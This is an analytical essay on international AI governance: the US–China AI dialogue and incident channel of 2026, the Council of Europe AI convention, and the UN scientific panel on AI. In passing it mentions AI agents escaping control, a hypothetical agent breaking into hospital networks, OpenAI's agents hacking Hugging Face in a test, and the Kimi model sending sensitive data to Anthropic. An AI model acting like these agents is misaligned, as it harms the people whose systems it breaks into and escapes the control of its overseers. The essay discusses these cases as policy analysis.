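Chinese leaders have several reasons for this, according to Freeman and McFarland. They suspect that safety arrangements make American patrols near China seem legitimate and encourage riskier behaviour, as a seatbelt might encourage a speeding driver. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to reply until the leaders settle on a position. Ruhl suggests partly remedying this last problem with a text channel on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without answering it.

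The success in 2020 came when Beijing itself feared an imminent attack and wanted information. There may have been others, since most crisis communications are secret.

Political disputes have interrupted even routine meetings. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provides for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, somewhat like the Soviet–American reviews. Beijing cancelled these talks and two other defence dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan (South China Morning Post, *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*). The maritime talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, after a gap of more than two years (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). By contrast, the Soviet and American navies kept meeting during the much worse quarrel over Afghanistan.

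### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the Chinese side included the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the internet regulator, and the ministries for science and industry. The list includes no defence ministry from either side, although soldiers and sailors had been the main users of several Cold War confidence-building measures.

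The two governments published separate accounts. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Beijing criticised American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) also covered global governance and economic development. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the foreign ministry's summary, found very limited consensus and no agreement.

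On the day of the meeting, Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, suggested strict human control over nuclear weapons as a first goal, calling it "a low bar to clear" (Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons, but China had not. Six months after the meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

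The Lima statement resembles the 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It does not create a channel, require any notice or explain what counts as human control. Compliance with such a statement can't be checked, but later negotiators can quote it, as Soviet and American officials did when they signed the 1987 agreement. The Chinese government distrusted most American proposals to reduce risk, so agreeing to even an obvious principle was a concession.

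### The incident channel of 2026

Donald Trump returned to office two months after Lima. Calls for AI talks revived in May 2026, when Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model raised security concerns (MacCarthy and Schonander, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026). Trump visited China that month and agreed with Xi to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

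Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a firmer agreement. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The close match was an improvement on the conflicting accounts of Geneva.

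But the announcements did not explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was still planning to propose a notification process. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

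These dangers may give Beijing more reason to answer than a quarrel over a balloon did. Suppose an AI agent built on a freely available Chinese model starts breaking into hospital networks in both countries, and nobody knows who launched it. China would gain little by staying silent. But its officials would need to know in advance which office should send a warning, how serious an attack must be to warrant one, and whether to include technical details. Those details could help the other side stop the agent, but could also reveal a weakness that the other side's intelligence services might exploit. A missile launch is simpler to report because it has an obvious start and the other side's satellites will probably see it anyway.

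Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Taken literally, this goes far beyond Lima, because it covers all such decisions, not only nuclear ones. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

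Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that someone switched the system on a week earlier. Without a written text, the two armed forces have no wording to refer to if they disagree about which meaning their leaders intended.

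### Model or label?

Outside experts have used the Cold War measures as models. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems based on the 1972 naval rules. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, also cited those rules as a model for managing the rivalry with the United States. Ruhl proposed combining an AI hotline with a counterpart to the 1971 accidents agreement, under which each country would give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems.

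Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, preferred a more recent precedent, the 1998 maritime agreement. Writing just before the September talks, they recommended a standing body that would define AI incidents, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The maritime talks have a poor record in years when relations are bad, but Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if they meet regularly, keep a narrow scope and offer both sides something useful.

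The case that these ideas influenced the governments is weak. Before the September summit, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) were already calling the plan a hotline in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*. In his October interview, Bessent justified the channel by citing current dangers, including a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A dialogue and a channel resemble what Ruhl and others had proposed, but they are also the two most obvious things for rival governments to set up.

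The choice of negotiators weakens the comparison with the 1972 naval agreement. Admirals and their staffs worked out that agreement, whereas a treasury secretary and a vice premier who were also handling trade negotiated the September channel. For now "hotline" is mainly a label, because the governments have published none of the procedures that made the older measures useful. It could still become a model if officials copy those procedures, and work on military crisis communications, which the two governments also agreed to speed up, may help them do so (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

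### Scientists and retired generals

Unofficial talks, often called Track 2, started well before Geneva. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing spent five years bringing together experts on AI and national security in neutral countries, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes. In March 2024 leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They jointly warned that unsafe AI could bring "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

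The precedent usually cited is the Pugwash movement, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Its members discussed arms control privately and took ideas home to their governments. Historians often credit these contacts with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Beijing scientists referred to this history in general terms, recalling that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe.

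Pugwash also depended on participants their governments trusted. Many AI scientists have that trust, but competing companies hold some of the most important technical knowledge and have commercial reasons not to share it. Unofficial talks are most useful for conveying a specific message. Freeman and McFarland partly credit them for the success in 2020, because American defence officials learned through private contacts how seriously Beijing feared an attack. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledges the role of unofficial talks but considers direct talks between governments irreplaceable.

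### A first step, or a substitute for limits

Kennedy called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow (Kennedy, 1963). Some proposals for AI follow the same reasoning. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with information sharing that requires little of either side and building up to political cooperation. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the September talks consider the pace of frontier development.

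R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them lead to enforceable limits, which it predicts other countries would exploit to catch up with American companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also started with talks.

The opposite criticism is that a government can set up a hotline to look responsible while it continues an arms race. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the hotline's strongest advocates, complained in 1984 that it had not led to many further measures for calming crises. The superpowers' combined nuclear arsenals grew for more than twenty years after the line opened. China's complaint about seatbelts is similar, since Beijing would rather the United States stopped its patrols than made them safer.

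The dates of the Cold War agreements partly support the optimists. The partial test ban followed the hotline within seven weeks. Leaders signed the first limits on strategic missiles the day after the naval agreement, and a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles came three months after the risk reduction centres. But in each case the two governments were already negotiating the limits, so the smaller measures probably did not cause them. The published purpose of the AI dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither government has announced a parallel negotiation on limits.

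## 2024: the Council of Europe convention and earlier human rights treaties

Three days after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, European ministers in Strasbourg adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law came from the Council of Europe, which had already written treaties on data protection, biomedicine and cybercrime. The convention reuses parts of several older treaties but omits the court and the expert monitors that make some of them effective. By late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

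### The organisation and its committees

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949. It is separate from the EU, but its 46 members include all 27 EU countries, along with others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. The Council cannot pass laws for its members, so it works largely by writing treaties that each state can choose whether to join.

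In September 2019 the Council of Europe's member governments told an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, according to *The Council of Europe’s Feasibility Study on AI*. Russia was still a member, and Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that all 47 member states would have to agree before a treaty could go ahead. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, shortly before negotiations on a text began.

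Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* describes several options from the committee's feasibility study of December 2020. Governments could add a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, update the data protection or cybercrime convention, or write a new treaty. They chose a new treaty. A protocol could have put the new rules under the Strasbourg court, but only European states can join the human rights convention.

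A second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, along with the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

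### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A signature shows support, but a state takes on the treaty's duties only by ratifying it. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

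The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. Switzerland is one candidate, since its government decided in 2025 to ratify. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists the Swiss path to ratification on the programme of an anniversary conference in Zurich.

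| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | November 1950 | September 1953 | 34 |
| Convention 108 on data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | 56 |
| Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities | February 1995 | February 1998 | 36 |
| Oviedo Convention on biomedicine | April 1997 | December 1999 | 32 |
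| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 31 |
| Framework Convention on AI | September 2024 | April 2027 at the earliest | 31 or more |

The delay is therefore not yet unusual, but the AI convention has been slow to gain ratifications. The cybercrime convention had four at the same age.

### What the convention covers

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The word "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and that guidance or other non-binding measures might be enough.

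Article 3 requires a state to apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time. The drafters accepted that voluntary measures could count, so a government might rely partly on something like the G7 code of conduct.

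The same article contains three exemptions. States need not apply the convention to AI that protects their national security interests, though they must still obey international law and respect their own democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered unless it involves national security. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A new frontier model is therefore largely uncovered until its release, although the safety institutes consider the months before release the best time to test it.

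Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, documenting and reducing the risks of AI systems. They must also assess whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them. Each state decides which uses it considers incompatible with human rights, and the convention itself bans none.

### A refused benefit

Suppose the convention is in force and a woman in a country that has ratified it applies to a government agency for a disability benefit. An AI system gives her application a low score, and the agency rejects it. The drafters had such cases in mind, since they named the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

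Article 16 obliges the state to have a process for assessing the system's risks before the agency starts using it, including tests where appropriate. Article 14 entitles the woman to enough information to contest the refusal and to a way of complaining to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the drafters suggested that these include a human review. If she applied through a chatbot, the state should try to ensure that she knew she was dealing with a machine.

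The convention's protections have limits. The duties to document and share information apply only if the AI system could "significantly affect human rights". A person can demand the information needed to contest a decision only if AI at least "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what these phrases mean. An agency could argue that an official who glanced at an AI-generated score before signing the decision letter had made the decision alone. The convention also requires states to provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require them.

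If the agency had hired a company to run the system, the woman would have the same protection, because the company would be acting for a public authority. Her position changes if a private insurer uses similar software to refuse her health cover. What the convention then requires depends on the declaration her government has made:

| Declaration by | Choice | Consequence for the insurer's customer |
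|---|---|---|
| Norway | Applies the convention's obligations to companies | The same protection as against a public agency |
| European Union | Applies them through its AI Act | Protection under the Act, which classes risk assessment for health insurance as high-risk |
| Ukraine | Takes "other appropriate measures" | Unclear, because the declaration does not describe the measures |

Only these three had made such declarations by October 2026. Ukraine's may matter little in the long run, since Ukraine wants to join the EU and would then have to apply the AI Act. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

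### The argument over private companies

The choice in Article 3 was a late compromise. The United States, supported by some other non-European governments, wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to companies. This position suited American technology firms, but it also reflected American law. Constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrain the government, and Congress had passed no general AI law that the negotiators could offer as a way to meet stricter obligations.

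The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the convention to cover companies. The EU was preparing to bind companies operating in Europe through its AI Act, and a broad treaty would have brought their foreign competitors closer to the same standard. In EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission describes the Act as the first comprehensive regulation of AI and as setting a global standard. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises that the setting of the negotiations affected how the convention deals with public and private users of AI.

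The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, could comment on the draft but not change it. Its legal affairs committee welcomed the text, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024). But Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member who prepared the committee's report, proposed amendments, which appear in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly regretted the lighter treatment of companies and urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies, as Norway later did.

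The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, had staff in the EU's delegation. He nevertheless warned in March 2024, just before the last round of talks, that the draft was so general that countries would apply it inconsistently. Civil society groups objected to the choice given to countries over companies and to the national security exemption. When the convention opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Reuters that the text was full of caveats and applied a double standard in favour of companies.

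The critics' case is most convincing on reservations, by which a state joins a treaty but opts out of part of it. Article 34 forbids almost all of them, but the declaration under Article 3 has much the same effect on the most disputed subject in the treaty. In the convention's defence, a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" is still bound to do something about private companies and to report on what it has done. The drafters also wrote that they expected such states to develop their approach over time.

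### Which treaties the drafters used

The explanatory report is unusually good evidence of influence because the drafters name some of their sources clause by clause.

| Feature of the AI convention | Older source | What the drafters acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Effective remedies | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 13 | They used its legal terms, along with those of a UN and an inter-American treaty |
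| Privacy | Convention 108 | They named it in the preamble and cited its updated version as a relevant safeguard |
| Special terms for federal states | Budapest Convention, Article 41 | They cited it as a precedent |
| Exclusion of national defence | The Council's founding statute of 1949 | They took the wording from it |
| Definition of an AI system | OECD definition of 2023 | They took the wording from it |
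| General duties, with the detail left to states | National minorities convention | They listed the treaty but did not link it to this feature |
| A general treaty that later ones can extend | Oviedo Convention | They listed the treaty but did not link it to this feature |

Convention 108 is the precedent people usually name for the AI convention, and the planners had it in mind from the beginning. The Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* of 2020 cites it with the Oviedo and Budapest conventions to show that the organisation had long guided technological development. The AI convention follows Convention 108 on privacy. But Convention 108 covers the public and private sectors alike, and the AI convention departs from it on private-sector coverage, the question that divided the negotiators most.

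The Budapest Convention was probably a more important model for the AI convention than the one clause acknowledged as coming from it would suggest. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to write it, and US ratification in 2006 showed that a European organisation could produce a treaty the United States would join. Both treaties also take effect after the same number of ratifications, but this is weak evidence of copying because the drafters describe the rule as the Council's normal practice.

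The AI convention and the 1995 national minorities convention are both called "framework conventions" and have a similar form. The 1995 treaty mostly sets goals for governments instead of giving individuals rights they can claim in court, and it leaves governments wide discretion over how to reach those goals. The Oviedo Convention states general principles on medicine and human dignity, and governments have since added protocols on cloning, transplants, medical research and genetic testing. The AI convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. An earlier Council of Europe draft was more explicit and mentioned "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. Governments could still add a protocol on welfare systems or policing, but they are not required to.

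### No court and no independent experts

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a person who has tried the national courts without success can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments are binding. The AI convention does not give individuals that right. If two governments disagree about what it means, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or find some other peaceful solution.

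The national minorities convention has no court either, but independent experts read each government's report, usually visit the country, and publish an opinion on its record. On 3 December 2026 an expert body issued recommendations on how Ukraine protects its minorities, even though the country was at war (Council of Europe, 2026). Three months earlier another group had published its first full evaluation of Ukraine under the Council's convention on violence against women (Council of Europe, *Ukraine*, 2026). Such experts cannot force a government to act, but they can publicly contradict what it says about its own record.

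The AI convention relies on a Conference of the Parties, in which governments discuss one another's progress. Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining and then "periodically". The conference can make only non-binding recommendations and has no fixed schedule of meetings. National bodies oversee the AI systems themselves, and Article 26 requires these bodies to be independent and properly resourced. In relying on a conference of governments, the convention stays closer to the data protection and cybercrime conventions, whose committees also consist of government representatives.

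The convention probably has no court because non-European states took part. The United States was very unlikely to accept the jurisdiction of judges in Strasbourg. Their participation is a weaker explanation for the lack of independent experts, because Israel signed the AI convention and has also joined the Council's convention on human trafficking, which has its own expert body. A group of experts that reviewed AI use in each country would have been a smaller concession than a court, and the explanatory report does not discuss why the negotiators did not create such a group.

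The European Convention on Human Rights fills part of the gap for people in Europe. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life under that treaty. The woman who lost her disability benefit might bring a similar case and eventually take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. An applicant in Canada, Japan or the United States could not, so the AI convention has the least support from other institutions in the countries whose participation required the largest concessions in the negotiations.

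### Wide membership or strong duties

American membership would mainly affect how American public authorities use AI. It would bring American developers under the convention's full obligations only if the US government chose to apply them. This weakens one argument that supporters of the compromise can make, that a treaty for Europeans alone would have missed most leading AI developers because they are American. Membership would still be valuable, since governments use AI in policing, immigration and welfare, where a mistake can do serious harm.

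So far the concessions have brought signatures from outside Europe but no ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance makes ratification unlikely soon. As with the Paris climate agreement, light obligations may not be enough to secure American participation. The EU, the only party to ratify, already has much stricter rules of its own. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

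The older conventions suggest that countries may take years to join. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention, and Convention 108 was 32 years old when Uruguay became its first party from outside Europe. However, both treaties were already in force by then and had working committees that a new member could join.

A stricter text would have changed little inside the EU, where the AI Act already applies, but it would have mattered more in other European countries, most of which are not bound by the Act. Those governments can still accept the stricter obligations by making the same declaration as Norway when they ratify.

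## 2024 to 2025: the United Nations compares the models and creates a scientific panel

The Council of Europe's convention, the G7 code and the early AI summits left out most of the world. In 2024 a UN advisory group looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only the seven G7 members had joined them all. The group proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy meeting under the UN. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, but governments had by then narrowed their tasks and gave them no new money.

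### Six institutions, six lessons

Guterres had told reporters in June 2023 that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. That October he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. The body's terms of reference invited it to consider the functions, form and timetable of "a new international agency".

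The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report of 21 December 2023 listed seven functions that an institution might perform, such as watching for new risks and supporting cooperation on data, computing capacity and talent, but did not choose a model. *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (United Nations, 2023) summarises the functions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) took the report as a sign that the search for a single institution had faded.

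The final version, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September 2024. It advised readers not to focus too heavily on "which institutional analogue is most suitable" and drew separate lessons from several institutions:

| Precedent | Lesson for AI | Difference the advisory body pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A shared understanding of the science makes it easier to agree on policy | No existing scientific panel suits AI well enough to copy |
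| ICAO | Countries can enforce safety standards by controlling access to their markets | Aviation is well established, and its civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones |
| FATF | Peer review and damage to reputation can work without a treaty | None |
| Financial Stability Board, created by the G20 in 2009 | A small body can watch for risks to a whole system | None |
| IAEA | States accept safeguards in return for access to technology | Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, and states control much of the material |
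| CERN | Countries can pool money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics |

The advisory body avoided a pointless argument over whether AI is "like" nuclear power by taking one function from each institution. But it was much more critical of some precedents than of others. It listed only advantages for the two financial bodies, while Neustadt and May would also have asked how finance differs from AI. FATF, for example, depends on banks to give its lists force, and AI has no obvious counterpart to those banks.

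### When an agency might be needed

The advisory body considered recommending an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement but decided against it for the time being. Its consultations had convinced members that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency, and that governments, which alone could create it, had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

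The members thought the answer might change if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested three possible thresholds:

- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024

An agency created in those circumstances might set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members also expected it to promote peaceful uses of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

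The advisory body did not specify how to measure any of the thresholds. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a supporter of an agency could have argued that the first threshold had been met, and an opponent could have replied that one incident in a test does not make AI uncontrollable. The advisory body left the decision to governments, the parties most likely to disagree about it.

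It also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and hard to understand. Its own historical example shows how slow a response can be. International limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Convention of 1899, but a full ban came only in 1993. Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* gives a similar example from aviation, where ICAO, founded in 1944, held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules.

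The members responded to this problem by proposing a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor developments and the new scientific panel could commission research on whether an agency had become necessary. This is a sensible way to avoid building an agency too early or too late, but it works only if somebody is responsible for it, and the resolution that created the panel does not mention the watching brief.

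### What the negotiators kept

The advisory body recommended seven measures: the panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build expertise and computing capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, so the report can have had little effect on the Compact's wording, although the negotiators did have the interim report. The Compact's section on AI, which the ITU reproduces, committed governments to establishing a scientific panel and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact as a whole, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*.

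An earlier draft had gone further. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists what the negotiators removed:

- The panel would no longer cover other emerging technologies or help to develop common definitions, assessment methods and ways of reducing risk.
- A Global Dialogue, with a lighter role, replaced a proposed International Contact Group.
- The wording on a global fund became weaker, and the initial amount of money disappeared.

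The last change mattered most to poorer countries. The advisory body had put the cost of building AI capacity at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, and it knew of no existing fund on that scale. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from an organisation of developing countries, describes financing as a key point throughout the negotiations.

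Talks on how the panel and the Dialogue would work began in New York in January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Spain and Costa Rica led them. By June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) had raised serious concerns about whether the two bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

Governments also tightened the limit on military subjects. The second revised draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that a third draft added an explicit clarification on 24 June. The final text limits all activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

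This limit probably made agreement easier, but it is hard to apply. The advisory body had rejected aviation as a close parallel because nobody can easily separate the civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital software can also find them in an air-defence system. The panel can presumably study the first use, but it will have to decide how much to say about a capability that serves both.

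The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution contains only two of the advisory body's seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the Dialogue, both in reduced form. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, while the advisory body had proposed two meetings a year. The advisory body had also wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents there, but the Assembly left this off its list of topics. The panel must produce one summary report a year, and can add thematic briefs if it considers them necessary. The advisory body had proposed quarterly digests and special reports on new risks as well.

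The Assembly did not create the AI office either. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. Disclosure reduces the danger of AI companies buying influence, but voluntary contributions do not give the panel a reliable income.

### Forty experts

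The panel's 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates, gives "due consideration" to governments' nominations and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

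| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 individual experts |
| Who chooses the scientists | Elected scientific leaders, largely from nominations | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the summary line by line | No power of approval; they can give their views at Assembly meetings |
| Main reports | A cycle lasting several years | One summary report a year |

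The IPCC was nevertheless a model for part of this design. The advisory body named it as a precedent, along with the UN's radiation committee, the biodiversity panel and an Antarctic research committee. It also compared the AI panel's link to the policy dialogue with the IPCC's link to the UN climate conferences. Under the resolution, the panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is very close to how the IPCC describes its work. The biodiversity panel uses a similar phrase, so the drafters could have taken it from either.

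The best precedent for the panel's membership is the advisory body itself. Its members recommended a panel of 30 to 50 people, appointed through a mix of government nominations and individual applications, "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established". The panel the UN created is almost the same size as the advisory body, and its members also serve in a personal capacity. This is an unusually clear case of influence, because the designers named their source in advance. Few people would have mentioned the advisory body in a public debate about precedents, since it was only a year old.

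The panel also covers more than the International AI Safety Report, since it must assess opportunities and wider impacts as well as risks. Bengio has less control over the panel's work than over the report, because he is one of two co-chairs and they did not choose the other members. According to Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, the other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

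The UN only partly followed the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had proposed. It adopted the broad subject they proposed but chose an annual report and independent authors. As a result, the two assessments are more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended, and governments do not approve the text of either.

### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres's list of proposed members included two Americans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*.

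The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in August. When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted for the appointments (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

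The American delegate said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate. The United States also opposed the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, which had no such power either. American officials seem to object to the UN shaping the discussion of AI at all, and no change to the panel's rules would remove that objection.

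Other governments supported the panel for different reasons. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI's future. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The European Union, joined by countries including Australia, Canada and South Korea, emphasised scientific excellence and independence. These aims are partly compatible, but the panel has no money for capacity-building and can only assess the evidence on it.

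Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The resolution contains no equivalent of the IPCC's detailed procedures, so the panel's credibility will depend heavily on the rules its members write.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such connections but does not disqualify them. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one person without opposing the other 39.

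### A preliminary report and a first Dialogue

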